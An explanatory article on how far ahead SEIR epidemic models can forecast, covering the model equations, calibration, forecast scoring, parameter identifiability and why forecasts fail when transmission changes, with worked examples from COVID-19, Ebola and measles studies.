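# How far ahead SEIR epidemic models can forecast, and why they fail when transmission changes

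## SEIR models, calibration and the forecast horizon

An SEIR model is a mathematical model of an epidemic that divides a population into four groups: susceptible people, who can still catch the disease; exposed people, who are infected but cannot yet pass it on; infectious people; and recovered people, who no longer transmit it and, in the basic version, cannot catch it again. It is a compartmental model, which tracks how many people are in each disease state and how fast they move between states. William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the classic early compartmental model, which had no exposed group, in 1927. Epidemiologists have since applied models of this type to influenza, measles, Ebola and COVID-19.

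Modellers use SEIR models to forecast epidemics as well as to explain them. They choose parameter values that make the model reproduce recorded cases, hospital admissions or deaths, then run it past the last data point. These forecasts have often been useful for a week or two, and sometimes for longer, but many have gone badly wrong when a variant, a policy or a change in behaviour altered the rate of transmission. How far ahead they are useful depends on the disease, the data and the definition of a good forecast, on which forecasters disagree.

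### The equations

Write S, E, I and R for the number of people in each group and N for the whole population. In the form that appears in *Modeling and Characterizing the Growth of the Texas–New Mexico Measles Outbreak*, a paper on an outbreak of 2025, the daily changes are:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the average number of potentially infecting contacts an infectious person makes per day. A share S/N of those contacts are with susceptible people, so I infectious people cause βSI/N new infections a day. The latent rate σ is the daily rate at which exposed people become infectious, and 1/σ is the mean latent period. The recovery rate γ is the daily rate at which infectious people recover, and 1/γ is the mean infectious period. For the first COVID-19 wave in London, Rama, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of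 physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, took a latent period of 3.7 days and an infectious period of 2.5 days from the medical literature, which makes σ about 0.27 and γ 0.4 per day.

Suppose a city of one million has 900,000 susceptible and 2,000 infectious people, and β is 0.6. Each day, 0.6 × 2,000 × 0.9 = 1,080 people become infected and 0.4 × 2,000 = 800 stop being infectious, so the epidemic is growing.

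The basic SEIR model assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else at the same rate. It also assumes that a person's chance of leaving a group today does not depend on how long they have been in it, which makes the latent and infectious periods exponentially distributed. Ma (2020) points out in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* that real periods most likely have some other distribution. Modellers change these assumptions to suit the disease. For Ebola, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, divided the exposed group into several successive stages, which gives a more realistic spread of incubation times. Rama and colleagues split London's population into 16 age groups with a table of contact rates between them, because both contacts and the risk of death from COVID-19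 vary so much with age.

### R₀, R(t) and the growth rate

An infectious person makes β contacts a day for 1/γ days on average. In a wholly susceptible population that person therefore infects

R₀ = β/γ

others, the basic reproduction number. Once some people are immune, or once β has moved, the number that matters is the effective reproduction number, the average number of people infected by one infectious person under current conditions and immunity:

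R(t) = (β(t)/γ) × (S(t)/N)

In the invented city R₀ is 1.5 and R(t) is 1.35, which is also the ratio of 1,080 new infections to 800 recoveries. Above 1 the epidemic grows and below 1 it shrinks. (Neither quantity has anything to do with R, the recovered group, apart from an unlucky choice of letter.)

R(t) can fall because S shrinks as people catch the disease, and the equations track that. It can also rise or fall because β(t) changes, for example when people stay at home, schools reopen or a more contagious variant arrives. The four equations don't determine when β(t) will change or by how much. Starting from an R₀ of 1.5, half the population has to catch the disease before depletion alone brings R(t) down to 0.75, whereas a lockdown that halves contacts can do it in days. If the fitted model does not represent that change, the forecaster faces a structural break.

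R(t) has no unit of time. A reproduction number of 2 could mean doubling every few days or every few months, depending on how long each round of infection takes. The growth rate r, the daily rate of exponential growth or decline in infections, supplies the missing speed, and the doubling time is ln(2)/r. Ma derives r for the SEIR model from the early phase, when S is close to N. The equations for E and I are then linear, and both groups settle into growth proportional to e^(rt). Substituting that into the two equations gives (r + σ)E = βI and (r + γ)I = σE. Multiply them together, cancel E and I, and what remains is (r + σ)(r + γ) = σβ, which has the solution

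r = [−(σ + γ) + √((σ − γ)² + 4σβ)] / 2

Dividing the same expression by σγ instead turns it into a formula for the reproduction number:

R₀ = (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ)

Later in the epidemic, the same relations hold approximately with R(t) in place of R₀, as long as S changes slowly. With the London values, an R₀ of 1.5 gives an r of about 0.073 per day and a doubling time of 9.5 days. An R₀ of 2 gives an r of 0.134 per day and a doubling time of just over five days. If β halves, so that R(t) drops from 1.5 to 0.75, infections eventually shrink by about 4% a day.

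Surveillance data show the growth rate r fairly directly but reveal almost nothing about R₀, so for a new disease R₀ has to be calculated from r. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, note that several equations link the two. The choice of equation substantially changes the estimate. In an example from *Quantifying Uncertainty in Infectious Disease Mechanistic Models* (2021), growth of 0.1 per day with latent and infectious periods of five days each gives an R₀ of 2.25. With the London periods, the same growth gives 1.71. If every infection instead takes exactly ten days to produce the next, which is the mean in the five-plus-five case, the formula R₀ = e^(rT), where T is the time between one infection and the next, gives 2.72.

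A forecast for next week can be accurate even if R₀ is wrong, as long as the growth rate r is right, but predicting the effect of a policy requires the right R₀ too. For example, a 45% cut in contacts lowers an R₀ of 1.71 to 0.94, and the epidemic shrinks, but it lowers an R₀ of 2.25 to 1.24, and the epidemic keeps growing.

### From infections to reported counts

Nobody observes S, E or I. Health agencies record positive tests, hospital admissions and deaths, which are a fraction of infections and arrive late. A forecaster therefore needs an observation model, a rule that converts the model's infections into the counts an agency would publish. In general form:

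expected count on day t = ρ × Σ w(d) × (new infections on day t − d)

The reported fraction ρ is the share of infections that ever appear in the series, and w(d) is the share of those that appear d days after infection. For admissions, ρ is the probability that an infection leads to hospital admission. For deaths, it is the infection fatality ratio times the share of deaths that officials register.

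Actual counts vary around the expected count. King and colleagues model weekly reports with a negative binomial distribution. Its mean μ is the number of people who pass from the exposed to the infectious group that week, multiplied by a reporting probability, and its variance is μ + kμ². The constant k measures noise beyond that of a Poisson distribution, in which k is zero. Rama and colleagues generated artificial epidemics with noise equivalent to k = 0.01. At 1,000 expected cases a week, this gives a standard deviation of about 105, against 32 for a Poisson distribution.

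Models account for delays in different ways. For the London deaths, Rama and colleagues add a group for people who have died and another for deaths that officials have notified, and estimate the average delay between the two from the data. In *Model Families for Multi-Criteria Decision Support* (2023), a hospital model multiplies the case series by a hospitalisation rate calibrated over a recent window. The modeller can also supply a factor that changes the rate over time, or leave it at 1 if no systemic change falls within the calibration or forecast period. That condition is doubtful when a variant with different severity is spreading.

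If the reported fraction ρ is constant, a wrong value for it does not bias the estimate of r, because a tenth of an exponential curve grows at the same rate as the whole. A drifting fraction does bias the estimate. If testing expands so that ρ doubles over four weeks, the apparent growth rate rises by about 0.025 per day, and a level epidemic seems to double over those four weeks. *Predicting Subnational Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic Dynamics from Sociodemographic Indicators* makes the same distinction for West Africa. Misreporting that is random across places and dates should have little effect on growth estimates, while systematic differences, for instance between towns and villages, may distort them.

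The forecaster also has to estimate how many people are in each group on the first day, and the data don't record some groups. Shams Eddin, El Hajj and colleagues (2025) compared models on US data in *Systematic Comparison of Different Compartmental Models for Predicting COVID-19 Progression*. Their records of recoveries were incomplete, so they assumed that everyone recovers or dies within 14 days. They also set the exposed group at five times the confirmed cases. Such choices are defensible, but they affect the first weeks of every forecast.

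### Calibration

Calibration means choosing parameter values and starting conditions so that the model reproduces observed data. The calibration window is the period of past data the modeller uses to do this. With each new forecast, the modeller can move the whole window forward (a rolling window) or keep its start date and extend it to include newer data (an expanding window). Modellers usually fix the parameters that clinical studies can supply and calibrate the rest. Rama and colleagues fixed the latent and infectious periods, the contact rates and the fatality ratios. For London, they calibrated only R₀, between 1.3 and 3, and the delay in notifying deaths, between 7 and 35 days.

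Least squares is the oldest method and still a common one. The modeller searches for the parameter values θ that minimise

Σ (xᵢ − fᵢ(θ))²

where xᵢ is the observed count at time i and fᵢ(θ) the model's count. It is quick, and Ma lists what it takes for granted. A miss of 50 cases counts the same on a day with 100 cases as on a day with 5,000. Errors on successive days are independent, although today's cases infect tomorrow's. Taking logarithms first changes the weights and therefore the answer: Ma simulated an SEIR epidemic, fitted an exponential curve to it both ways, and got different growth rates from the same data. Least squares on its own also gives no measure of uncertainty.

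Maximum likelihood fixes some of this. The modeller chooses a probability distribution for the counts, such as the negative binomial, and finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Ma distinguishes two kinds of error that the distribution may have to cover. Observation error comes from sources such as missed cases and typing mistakes, and one week's error need not affect the next. Process error comes from randomness in who infects whom, and it carries forward because a chance rise in infections one week leads to more infections in the following weeks.

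Bayesian inference goes a step further and treats the parameters as uncertain quantities with a distribution of their own:

posterior(θ | data) ∝ likelihood(data | θ) × prior(θ)

The prior describes what the modeller knew before seeing the data, for example from hospital studies of the infectious period. The posterior is the set of parameter values that remain plausible after the data, each weighted by its plausibility. *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (Grinsztajn, Semenova and colleagues, 2020) is a tutorial on fitting compartmental models this way in Stan, a programming language for statistics. When modellers can't write down the likelihood, they can use simulation instead. Rama and colleagues simulated many random epidemics with different parameter values and kept those whose weekly counts were close to the observed counts, giving recent weeks more weight.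 Their forecast was the continuation of these runs past the last data point. More commonly, the forecaster draws many parameter sets from the posterior, runs the model forward with each, adds observation noise, and takes the median and intervals of the resulting curves.

A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate, partly because several parameter sets may fit equally well. Modellers often skip checking whether a given model and data set can determine a single set of values, according to *Assessing parameter identifiability in compartmental dynamic models using a computational approach*. Suppose a city of one million has 20,000 reported cases. If the authorities record one infection in two, 4% of the city has had the disease; if they record one in ten, 20% has. A model can reproduce the reported curve under either assumption, with a somewhat higher β if more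 people are immune. The forecasts then diverge, because the next 20,000 reports mean that another 4% of the population has been infected in the first case and another 20% in the second, where the peak comes much sooner.

The other reason is that the calibration data contain no information about future β. Gleeson, Murphy and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating COVID-19 SEIR models with time-varying effective contact rates*, describe the model used to advise the Irish government. They worked backwards through the SEIR equations from daily confirmed cases to the transmission rate, then smoothed the result. Accurate calibration is crucial, as they say, because the past course of the disease strongly affects the model's predictions. But a β that can change from day to day can reproduce nearly any past curve, so a good fit is almost no evidence that next month's forecast will be accurate. The forecaster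 has to supply the future β, and the simplest choice is to hold it at its latest estimate.

Rama and colleagues calibrated an SEIR-type model that did not account for interventions in two ways, one using ordinary simulations and the other using a neural network trained to satisfy the model's equations. Both methods forecast artificial epidemics with a constant β better than a simple data-driven baseline at one to four weeks ahead, but both did worse than the baseline on London's first wave.

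A model can also fit the data broadly and still misrepresent the epidemic's dynamics. King and colleagues fitted a stochastic SEIR model to the 2014 Ebola data and matched the general trend, but simulations from the fitted model varied much more from week to week than the real counts for Guinea, Liberia and the region as a whole. They took this as a warning against reading those outbreaks as plain SEIR dynamics. For Liberia in the same year, *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* compares mechanistic models with curves that include no transmission mechanism. The two approaches gave different answers about whether the epidemic was heading for catastrophe or slowing down.

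### Forecasts and scenario projections

Much of the public argument about failed COVID-19 "predictions" confused forecasts with scenario projections. A forecast is an unconditional prediction of what will happen. A scenario projection describes what would happen under a stated condition, such as contacts falling by a third or a vaccine reaching 80% of adults. Forecasts rest on assumptions too, but Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* that a forecaster tries to include the uncertainty about those assumptions in one probability distribution, while a scenario modeller holds some of them fixed and usually puts no probability on them. If a set of scenarios spans the important uncertainties and the modellers attach a probability to each scenario, the weighted mixture is a forecast.

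Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, reviewed a project in which several teams made projections months ahead under shared scenarios. Unanticipated variants overturned the assumptions in 7 of 14 public rounds, on average 22 weeks in. That average measures how long the assumptions stayed close to reality, not how far ahead the models could forecast. They judged the models' calibration only on the scenarios and weeks where the assumptions had stayed close to reality. A poor match elsewhere would have shown that the scenario did not come true, not that the model was at fault.

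### Three criteria for the horizon

The forecast origin is the date on which someone makes a forecast, after which no data may enter it. The lead time h is the distance from the origin to the date the forecast is about, as in "14 days ahead". Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024), in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, index errors by both:

error(t + h, t) = F(t + h, t) − A(t + h)

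with F the forecast made at origin t and A the value that later occurred. A positive error is an overforecast.

"Horizon" has two meanings. In *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025), which presents software for collecting many teams' forecasts in one place, it means the number of steps ahead, typically one to four weeks. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2017) uses it in much the same way. In the second, more demanding sense, the horizon is how far beyond its origin a forecast stays good enough by a stated criterion. Submitting forecasts four weeks ahead does not show that they are good at that range. Three criteria for "good enough" are common.

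**Error under a threshold.** The forecaster divides the error by the size of the thing forecast, so that a town and a country are comparable:

normalised error = |F − A| / A

For a batch of forecasts, one can divide the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the observed values, or divide the root mean square error by the mean observed value, which gives large misses more weight. The horizon is the last lead time before the error crosses a chosen threshold, which was 10% in one Greek study. The choice of threshold is subjective, and is better based on how much error a hospital manager can tolerate. Percentage errors can become very large when counts are small. They also treat the two directions unequally, because an underforecast can be at most 100% wrong while an overforecast has no limit. Tabataba and colleagues compared six configurations of an SEIR model for US influenza using six error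 measures, and found that the ranking changed with the measure even when the quantity under study, such as the height of the peak, stayed the same.

**Better than a naive baseline.** Forecast skill is accuracy relative to a simple rule, most often persistence, the assumption that the latest value simply continues:

skill = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

Skill is positive when the model is more accurate than the baseline, and the horizon is the longest lead time at which this holds. Comparing against a baseline accounts for how difficult the forecast is, since an error of 20% is respectable when cases are doubling every week but poor when they have been level for a month. The horizon also depends on which baseline is used. Persistence is easy to beat in steady growth but hard to beat near a peak, and some evaluators choose a stronger baseline. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting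 from wastewater, uses ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own past.

**Interval coverage.** Most epidemic forecasts now come with prediction intervals. Coverage is the share of later observations that fall inside them, so 80% intervals should contain the truth about 80% of the time. The forecast horizon by this standard is the longest lead time at which they do. Howerton and colleagues found that, in weeks when the scenario assumptions held, the 95% intervals of the typical single model contained only about 40% of the case counts. Coverage alone is easy to game, however, because an interval from zero to the whole population always contains the truth.

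The weighted interval score deals with that by charging for width as well as for misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for the COVID-19 forecasts that US teams were submitting in bulk. For one interval from l to u, with nominal coverage 1 − α, and an observed value y, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y if y falls below l) + (2/α) × (y − u if y falls above u)

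The first term is the width. The others are zero when the interval contains y, and otherwise grow with the distance of the miss, more steeply for intervals that promised more. A forecast with median m and K intervals then scores

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

A lower score is better, and the score is in the units of the data (cases or beds). With no intervals, it reduces to the absolute error |y − m|. The score is proper, so forecasters cannot improve their average score by reporting something other than what they believe. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub used eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%. *EpiFlow* calls the score the de facto standard in the field. Forecasters can compute skill from it as well as from plain errors.

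The choice of score reflects a judgement about what matters in a forecast. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other with a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, and it favours the wider forecast. The weighted interval score, where lower is better, favours the narrower one (87.8 against 103.9) because its predictions were closer to 190. Bracher and colleagues argue that closer predictions are more useful if the count is hospital beds, because a manager planning for the 95th percentile would have prepared 128 beds with the narrower forecast and 118 with the wider one.

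### One forecast, three horizons

A hypothetical region has ten hospital districts and had 200 COVID-19 admissions in the latest week. Using a calibrated SEIR model, a forecaster estimates growth of 20% a week and projects it forward with 80% intervals for each district. But growth slows and then stops.

| Weeks ahead | Forecast | Observed | Model's error | Persistence error | Districts inside the 80% interval |
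|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 230 | 4% | 13% | 8 of 10 |
| 2 | 288 | 264 | 9% | 24% | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 346 | 290 | 19% | 31% | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | 415 | 300 | 38% | 33% | 2 of 10 |
| 5 | 498 | 290 | 72% | 31% | 1 of 10 |

With a 10% error threshold, the forecast horizon is two weeks. The model is more accurate than a persistence forecast of 200 for every week for the first three weeks, and less accurate from the fourth. Its prediction intervals keep their stated coverage for only one week. A press release could honestly give any of these three numbers as the horizon, and readers couldn't tell which it was unless the release also gave the criterion.

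Suppose the region's 80% interval for week three ran from 300 to 398. The observed 290 fell 10 below it, so the interval score is 98 + 10 × 10 = 198, and the weighted interval score with that single interval is (28 + 19.8)/1.5, or about 32. A tighter interval of 330 to 362 around the same median would have worsened the weighted score to about 47.

A single forecast is also weak evidence. Even if the districts were independent and the intervals well calibrated, five or fewer of the ten intervals would contain the observed value about 3% of the time. But the districts are not independent, because an error in β affects all their forecasts at once. Evaluators therefore repeat the forecast from many start dates and average the results separately at each lead time. Bracher and colleagues recommend this separation because scores at longer lead times vary more and can dominate an overall mean.

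### Cumulative counts and revised data

The same forecast looks far better in cumulative form. If the region had 3,000 admissions before the forecast origin, the forecast total five weeks later is 4,787 and the true total is 4,374, an error of 9%. The weekly forecast was off by 72% in that week, yet under the 10% threshold the horizon is now at least five weeks instead of two. Most of the total was already known on the day of the forecast, and the larger the known part, the smaller the percentage error. The absolute errors do accumulate from week to week, as Bracher and colleagues note, but a reader will not notice this on a chart where the model line closely follows a smooth, rising total.

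Calibrating to cumulative counts violates the independence that least squares assumes, because each day's total contains all the previous ones and the errors on successive days are therefore strongly correlated. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number*, a study of Ebola in 2014, rejects the practice for that reason. Sudhakar and colleagues make the same criticism of an early and much-publicised COVID-19 model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which fitted cumulative death rates.

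King and colleagues measured this effect by simulating 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and fitting a deterministic model, one without randomness, to both the weekly and the cumulative series. The estimates of R₀ were about right on average for both series. But the cumulative fits had much narrower confidence intervals, and their nominal 99% intervals contained the true R₀ only about 25% of the time. For Ebola in Sierra Leone, the deterministic model fitted to cumulative data gave a narrow band of forecast uncertainty that widened too slowly with lead time, while a stochastic model fitted to the raw weekly data gave a much broader band. Calibration to cumulative counts is still in use. The paper on the 2025 measles outbreak adds a fifth equation to the SEIR model, C′ = σE, so that modellers can calibrate to either series.

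Testing a model on data that have since been revised also makes its forecasts look too accurate. Agencies keep adding late reports to past days, so the newest figures are incomplete. Suppose an epidemic is level at 100 admissions a day, but on the day of the forecast the register shows 100, 90, 70 and 40 for the last four days because hospitals have not finished reporting. A model calibrated to those figures would show a steep decline that is not happening. A researcher who repeats the exercise a year later with the completed register would see four days of 100 and produce an excellent forecast that nobody could have made at the time. During the Ebola epidemic, the delays before cases reached national and World Health Organization databases were long and variable, so no fixed correction would have worked.

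The rule against using data from after the forecast origin therefore has to cover corrections to old data as well as new dates. A fair retrospective test uses the figures as they stood on the forecast date, which requires somebody to have archived them. The forecaster can also first estimate the reports still missing on that date, which epidemiologists call nowcasting, and calibrate to the result. Forecasts are better scored against the completed figures, which come closest to what happened. Evaluators need to say which version they used, because two teams with identical forecasts can report different horizons if one downloaded the data in June and the other in December.

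## Why forecast error grows when transmission is steady

Even with complete data, the right model and a transmission rate β that stays constant for months, a forecast gets worse with lead time. The forecaster has to estimate the growth rate r from a limited run of noisy counts, and any error in that estimate compounds daily, like an error in an interest rate.

### An error in the growth rate

While few people are immune, the number of infections h days ahead is I(t + h) = I(t)e^(rh). If the forecaster uses r + ε instead of the true r, the forecast divided by the truth is

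e^((r + ε)h) / e^(rh) = e^(εh)

The logarithm of that ratio is ε × h. So if the standard error of r is s, the standard error of the forecast on the log scale is about s × h. This error doubles when the lead time doubles, regardless of the epidemic's growth rate.

If s = 0.01 per day, the log error seven days ahead is 0.07, so a forecast one standard error too high is about 7% above the truth. At 28 days the log error is 0.28, and the same forecast is about 32% too high. The 95% bounds lie 1.96 standard errors from the central forecast, which at 28 days is a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, so a central forecast of 1,000 cases a day has a 95% range of about 580 to 1,730.

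An s of 0.01 is fairly good. With the London latent and infectious periods, it corresponds to an R(t) estimate of 1.5 ± 0.075. Longer calibration windows usually make s smaller, but only if β has been steady.

The forecaster also has to estimate the current level of infections. If that estimate is 10% too high, the forecast stays 10% too high for as long as growth is exponential, whereas the error from the growth rate r increases with time. If the two errors are independent, they combine to a log error of √(0.10² + 0.07²) = 0.12 at seven days, mostly from the starting level, and √(0.10² + 0.28²) = 0.30 at 28 days, almost all from r.

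If the starting level is exact and the growth rate is off by one standard error, s, the forecast error reaches a threshold τ after ln(1 + τ)/s days. With s = 0.01 per day, the error reaches 10% after 9.5 days and 20% after 18 days. Halving s doubles both times. The skill criterion, which compares the model with a persistence forecast, is much easier to meet here. At London's growth rate of 0.073 per day, cases multiply 7.7 times in 28 days, so a persistence forecast ends up 87% too low, and a model that is wrong by 32% still beats it easily.

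The error grows much faster in number of cases than in percentage terms, which matters for planning hospital beds. If an epidemic starts at 1,000 cases a day and grows at that rate, one standard error is about 120 cases at one week and about 2,500 at four weeks.

### What the data determine before the peak

Forecasting the peak, unlike forecasting next week's cases, requires separate values for β and γ, which the data may not determine. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine it uniquely, and practically identifiable if the available noisy data determine it closely enough to be useful.

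Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, tested how well β and γ can be estimated from noisy data in the SIR model, which is the SEIR model without the exposed group. They simulated an epidemic in a population of ten million with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, so that R₀ was 3, to resemble New York City before its lockdown in March 2020. Then they added random noise to the daily infections 1,000 times and fitted the model to each noisy series. The estimates of β and γ lay close to a line of slope 1, so when β was too high, γ was too high by about the same amount. The difference β − γ, which is the early growth rate, hardly varied, but the estimated R₀ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data ran until more than half the population had caught the disease.

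The noise in that simulation was severe early on. Its standard deviation was about 32,000 infections every day, which is modest next to a peak of more than 200,000 a day but swamps the first 80 days. They chose it for illustration. The reason for the line of slope 1 does not depend on the choice, however. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so the infectious share i follows

i(t) = i₀e^((β − γ)t)

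Adding the same amount to β and γ leaves this curve unchanged but raises each day's new infections, βi, by the same percentage. A forecaster could use that difference only if they knew the initial number of infections and the fraction reported, and health agencies seldom know either.

Melikechi and colleagues also worked out how slowly the evidence accumulates. Write δ for β − γ, and consider any pair of parameter values a distance ε from the true pair (the straight-line distance on a plot of β against γ). The smallest gap that can arise between the two epidemic curves is approximately

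(ε / (δ√2)) × (e^(δt) − 1) × i₀

and it arises when both rates shift equally. For their epidemic and ε = 0.03, which would lower R₀ from 3 to about 2.5, the gap on day 60 is about 670 people out of ten million. By day 96 it is about 100,000. The formula is an approximation, which they checked numerically for R₀ between 1.5 and 12 and for populations from ten thousand to ten million. It holds up to roughly 80% of the time to the peak, which here is day 96 of 120. Beyond that, the depletion of susceptible people is too large to ignore, and it begins to reveal R₀.

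They then asked how often a statistical test would tell such epidemics apart. With 60 days of data, perfect detection of infections, 20% noise and a 5% significance level, the test misses a shift of ε = 0.064 half the time. That shift changes an R₀ of 3 to about 2.2 or 6.7. If the true R₀ is 2.2, a forecast that assumes 3 overestimates total infections by nearly 10% of the population. If it is 6.7, the forecast duration of the epidemic is more than 20% too short.

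Their analysis of real cases, from New York City's first two weeks (29 February to 14 March 2020), shows the same pattern. They did not know the reported fraction, so they repeated the calibration with several assumed values:

| Assumed reported fraction | β | γ | β − γ | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.69 | 19.03 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 4.82 | 4.22 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 1.39 |
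| 25% | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 3.58 |

The growth rate is nearly the same in every row, while R₀ ranges from barely above 1 to more than 3.5. (A growth rate of 0.6 means cases double in little over a day, probably partly because testing expanded in those weeks.) Several rows are also implausible, such as the one with a γ of 4.22, which would make people infectious for less than six hours. A modeller who knows from clinical studies that the infectious period lasts days can discard those rows, and Melikechi and colleagues recommend using such outside information. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) simulated several epidemic models and found that measuring other quantities besides new cases substantially improved the estimates of the latent and recovery rates.

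The SEIR model is also ambiguous even with perfect data. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026), in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model*, prove that if the data are the number of infectious people, swapping the latent and recovery rates gives an identical curve, provided the starting numbers are adjusted to match. With London's values, a latent period of 3.7 days and an infectious period of 2.5 days in a wholly susceptible population give the same curve as a latent period of 2.5 days and an infectious period of 3.7 days in a population that is 68% susceptible. In their example, about 80% of a million starting guesses led a standard optimiser to the swapped pair instead of the true one.

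The two curves coincide both before and after the forecast origin, so either pair gives the same forecast of infectious people as long as β stays constant. Both pairs also give the same R(t), although their R₀ values differ. The ambiguity between β and γ does more harm to forecasts because the curves for different β and γ values agree before the peak and then separate.

### Next week's cases and the peak

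Two hypothetical SIR epidemics can end up far apart even though both start with one infectious person among ten million and grow at 0.14 per day.

| | Epidemic A | Epidemic B |
|---|---|---|
| β and γ, per day | 0.21 and 0.07 | 0.28 and 0.14 |
| R₀ | 3 | 2 |
| Infectious people on day 80 | 72,000 | 71,000 |
| Infectious people on day 87 | 187,000 | 181,000 |
| Day of the peak | 121 | 114 |
| Infectious people at the peak | 3.0 million | 1.5 million |
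| Share ever infected | 94% | 80% |

On day 80 a forecaster cannot tell from the number of infectious people which epidemic is under way. The epidemics differ by 3% in next week's figure but by a factor of two in the height of the peak. In the SIR model, infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R₀. The infectious share is then 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀, which depends on R₀ but not directly on the growth rate.

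The date of the peak is less uncertain than its height, because β − γ largely determines how long the epidemic takes to get through the population. The dates in the table are a week apart, and a standard error of 0.01 in the growth rate adds about three days either way. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) gives a broadly similar ranking. It compares eight summary statistics of the SIR model by how much a researcher can expect to learn about each from the data. R₀ and the final size were often poorly identified, while the initial growth rate and the timing and height of the peak did better. The result for height is more hopeful than the table suggests, but the analysis assumes data on how many people are infectious at a given time, which agencies rarely have.

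### Confinement in Spain

With a lockdown in force the question becomes whether there will be a peak at all. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, added a confined group to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, because they have essential jobs or ignore the rules, and confined people cannot catch the disease. In the long run a share p/(p + q) of susceptible people remain exposed to infection, so the reproduction number settles at

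R₀ × p/(p + q)

The lockdown ends the growth only if it brings the reproduction number below 1. Otherwise the epidemic slows, then resumes exponential growth at a lower rate until too few people are susceptible to sustain it. The curve bends in both cases, so a bend does not show that the lockdown is strong enough.

A model calibrated by Bayesian inference to Spain's active cases up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools closed, matched the past data well. But only 26% of the plausible parameter sets led to a peak through confinement. At one end of the 95% interval the epidemic flattened, and at the other it kept growing exponentially.

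Eighteen days of confinement were too few to tell whether the epidemic would keep growing or eventually shrink. With the values that Castro and colleagues fitted (β = 0.425, a removal rate of 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007), the long-run reproduction number is about 2, so the epidemic keeps growing. If p is 0.003 instead, the number is 0.93 and the epidemic eventually shrinks. The two curves differ by only 6% after 18 days of confinement, but by a factor of two after 60 days. Castro and colleagues call such fitted parameters "effective", meaning that they make the model reproduce the data. They are not biological measurements, and they imply an R₀ of about 20 and cases that stay active for 48 days.

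Spain's cases peaked around 18 April. This doesn't show whether 26% was a good forecast, because the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the last data point, and Castro and colleagues think this may have had a large effect.

Their most ambitious claim is that the limit is not due to bad data. They generated a noiseless series from the model itself, with parameters for which confinement fails, and calibrated the model to the growing phase of that series. The forecasts still varied widely, and 3% of the plausible futures had the epidemic under control. Adding data points did not always narrow the range. This is good evidence that very small errors are enough to spoil a forecast near the threshold, but it does not show that exact data would be useless, because their calibration method assumed observation noise of unknown size and so could not treat the series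 as exact. In the error formula of Melikechi and colleagues, the chance of confusing two parameter sets falls to zero as the noise does.

### Sensitivity, chaos and chance

Castro and colleagues compare epidemics to the weather but say that epidemic dynamics of this kind are not chaotic. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) write in their review *Predictability of Complex Systems* that tiny errors in a chaotic system grow until long-term prediction becomes impossible. Errors in the starting state of such a system grow exponentially even if the forecaster knows every parameter exactly. If errors double every five days, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by about 17 days, and another tenfold improvement adds about 17 more.

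In a growing epidemic with a steady β, an error in the starting state remains a constant percentage. The damage comes from errors in the parameters, and better estimates pay off in proportion: an r that is ten times more precise gives a horizon ten times as long, until the epidemic nears its peak. A single wave in a closed population with constant β cannot be chaotic, because the number of susceptible people only ever falls and the epidemic ends. (Models of endemic measles, with births and a seasonal β, can be chaotic for some parameter values.)

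Chance is a separate limit, and it applies even to a forecaster who knows β, γ and the starting state exactly, because who infects whom is partly luck. In the simplest stochastic version of the SIR model, the relative standard deviation that luck adds to a forecast during exponential growth never exceeds

√((β + γ) / ((β − γ) × I))

where I is the number of infectious people at the forecast origin. For β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07 this is 14% with 100 infectious people and 1.4% with 10,000. It levels off with lead time, whereas the error from r keeps growing. Real outbreaks vary more than this if a few people cause most of the infections.

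When there are only a few cases, whether an epidemic happens at all depends on chance. If R₀ is above 1, the probability that an outbreak fades out by itself is about (1/R₀)^I₀, where I₀ is the initial number of infectious people. For an R₀ of 1.5, that probability is 67% with one infectious person and under 2% with ten.

The size of an outbreak that is already under control is also hard to predict. According to *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds its mean when the reproduction number R is between about 0.41 and 1, even if the parameters are known perfectly.

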